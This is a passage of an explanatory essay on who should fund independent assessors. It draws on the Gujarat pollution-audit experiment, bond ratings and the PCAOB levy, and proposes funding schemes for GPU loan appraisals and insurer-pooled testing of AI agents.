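The clearest evidence on how to pay assessors comes from pollution audits. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to payment alone.

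| Who pays | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuers | Bond ratings, SOC 2 | Money is available wherever a company needs approval | The company usually picks the assessor too |
| Insurers | IIHS, town fire grades | They pay for mistakes and hold the claims | Each would rather let its rivals pay |
| Investors | Bond ratings before the 1970s | They want a warning before they buy | Results leak to people who have not paid, and investors may want high ratings on what they already own |
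| Everyone, through a levy | The US audit regulator | No client can withdraw the fee | It needs a law and a trustworthy body to spend the money |

Investor-paid assessments can be useful even if they cover only part of a market. Han Xia found in a 2014 paper that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering that company. A few large lenders could similarly commission their own review of a GPU operator and compare it with the rating the operator bought.

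A levy can fund inspections of assessors while clients continue to pay for the assessments. US listed companies hire their own financial auditors and pay a compulsory fee to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects those auditors. Journal of Accountancy reports that auditors failed to gather enough evidence significantly less often in the board's review of 2025 inspections than in 2024. One year's improvement could reflect better audits or easier inspections. A similar levy of 0.01% on the $680 billion of AI debt that the Federal Reserve counted by October would raise $68 million a year for inspections.

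For a GPU loan, the borrower can reasonably keep paying for the appraisal if the lenders choose the appraiser and the fee doesn't depend on the result. A joint fund is better suited to tests of agents, because many insurers would use the same results and none wants to pay for tests that its rivals can use for free. US insurers collect roughly $9 billion a year in cyber premiums, and some of those policies already cover agent risk. Contributing 0.1% of the premiums would raise about $9 million a year. The fund could assign testers at random and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Insurers would also have to share their claims data with the fund so that it could check which tests had been right.
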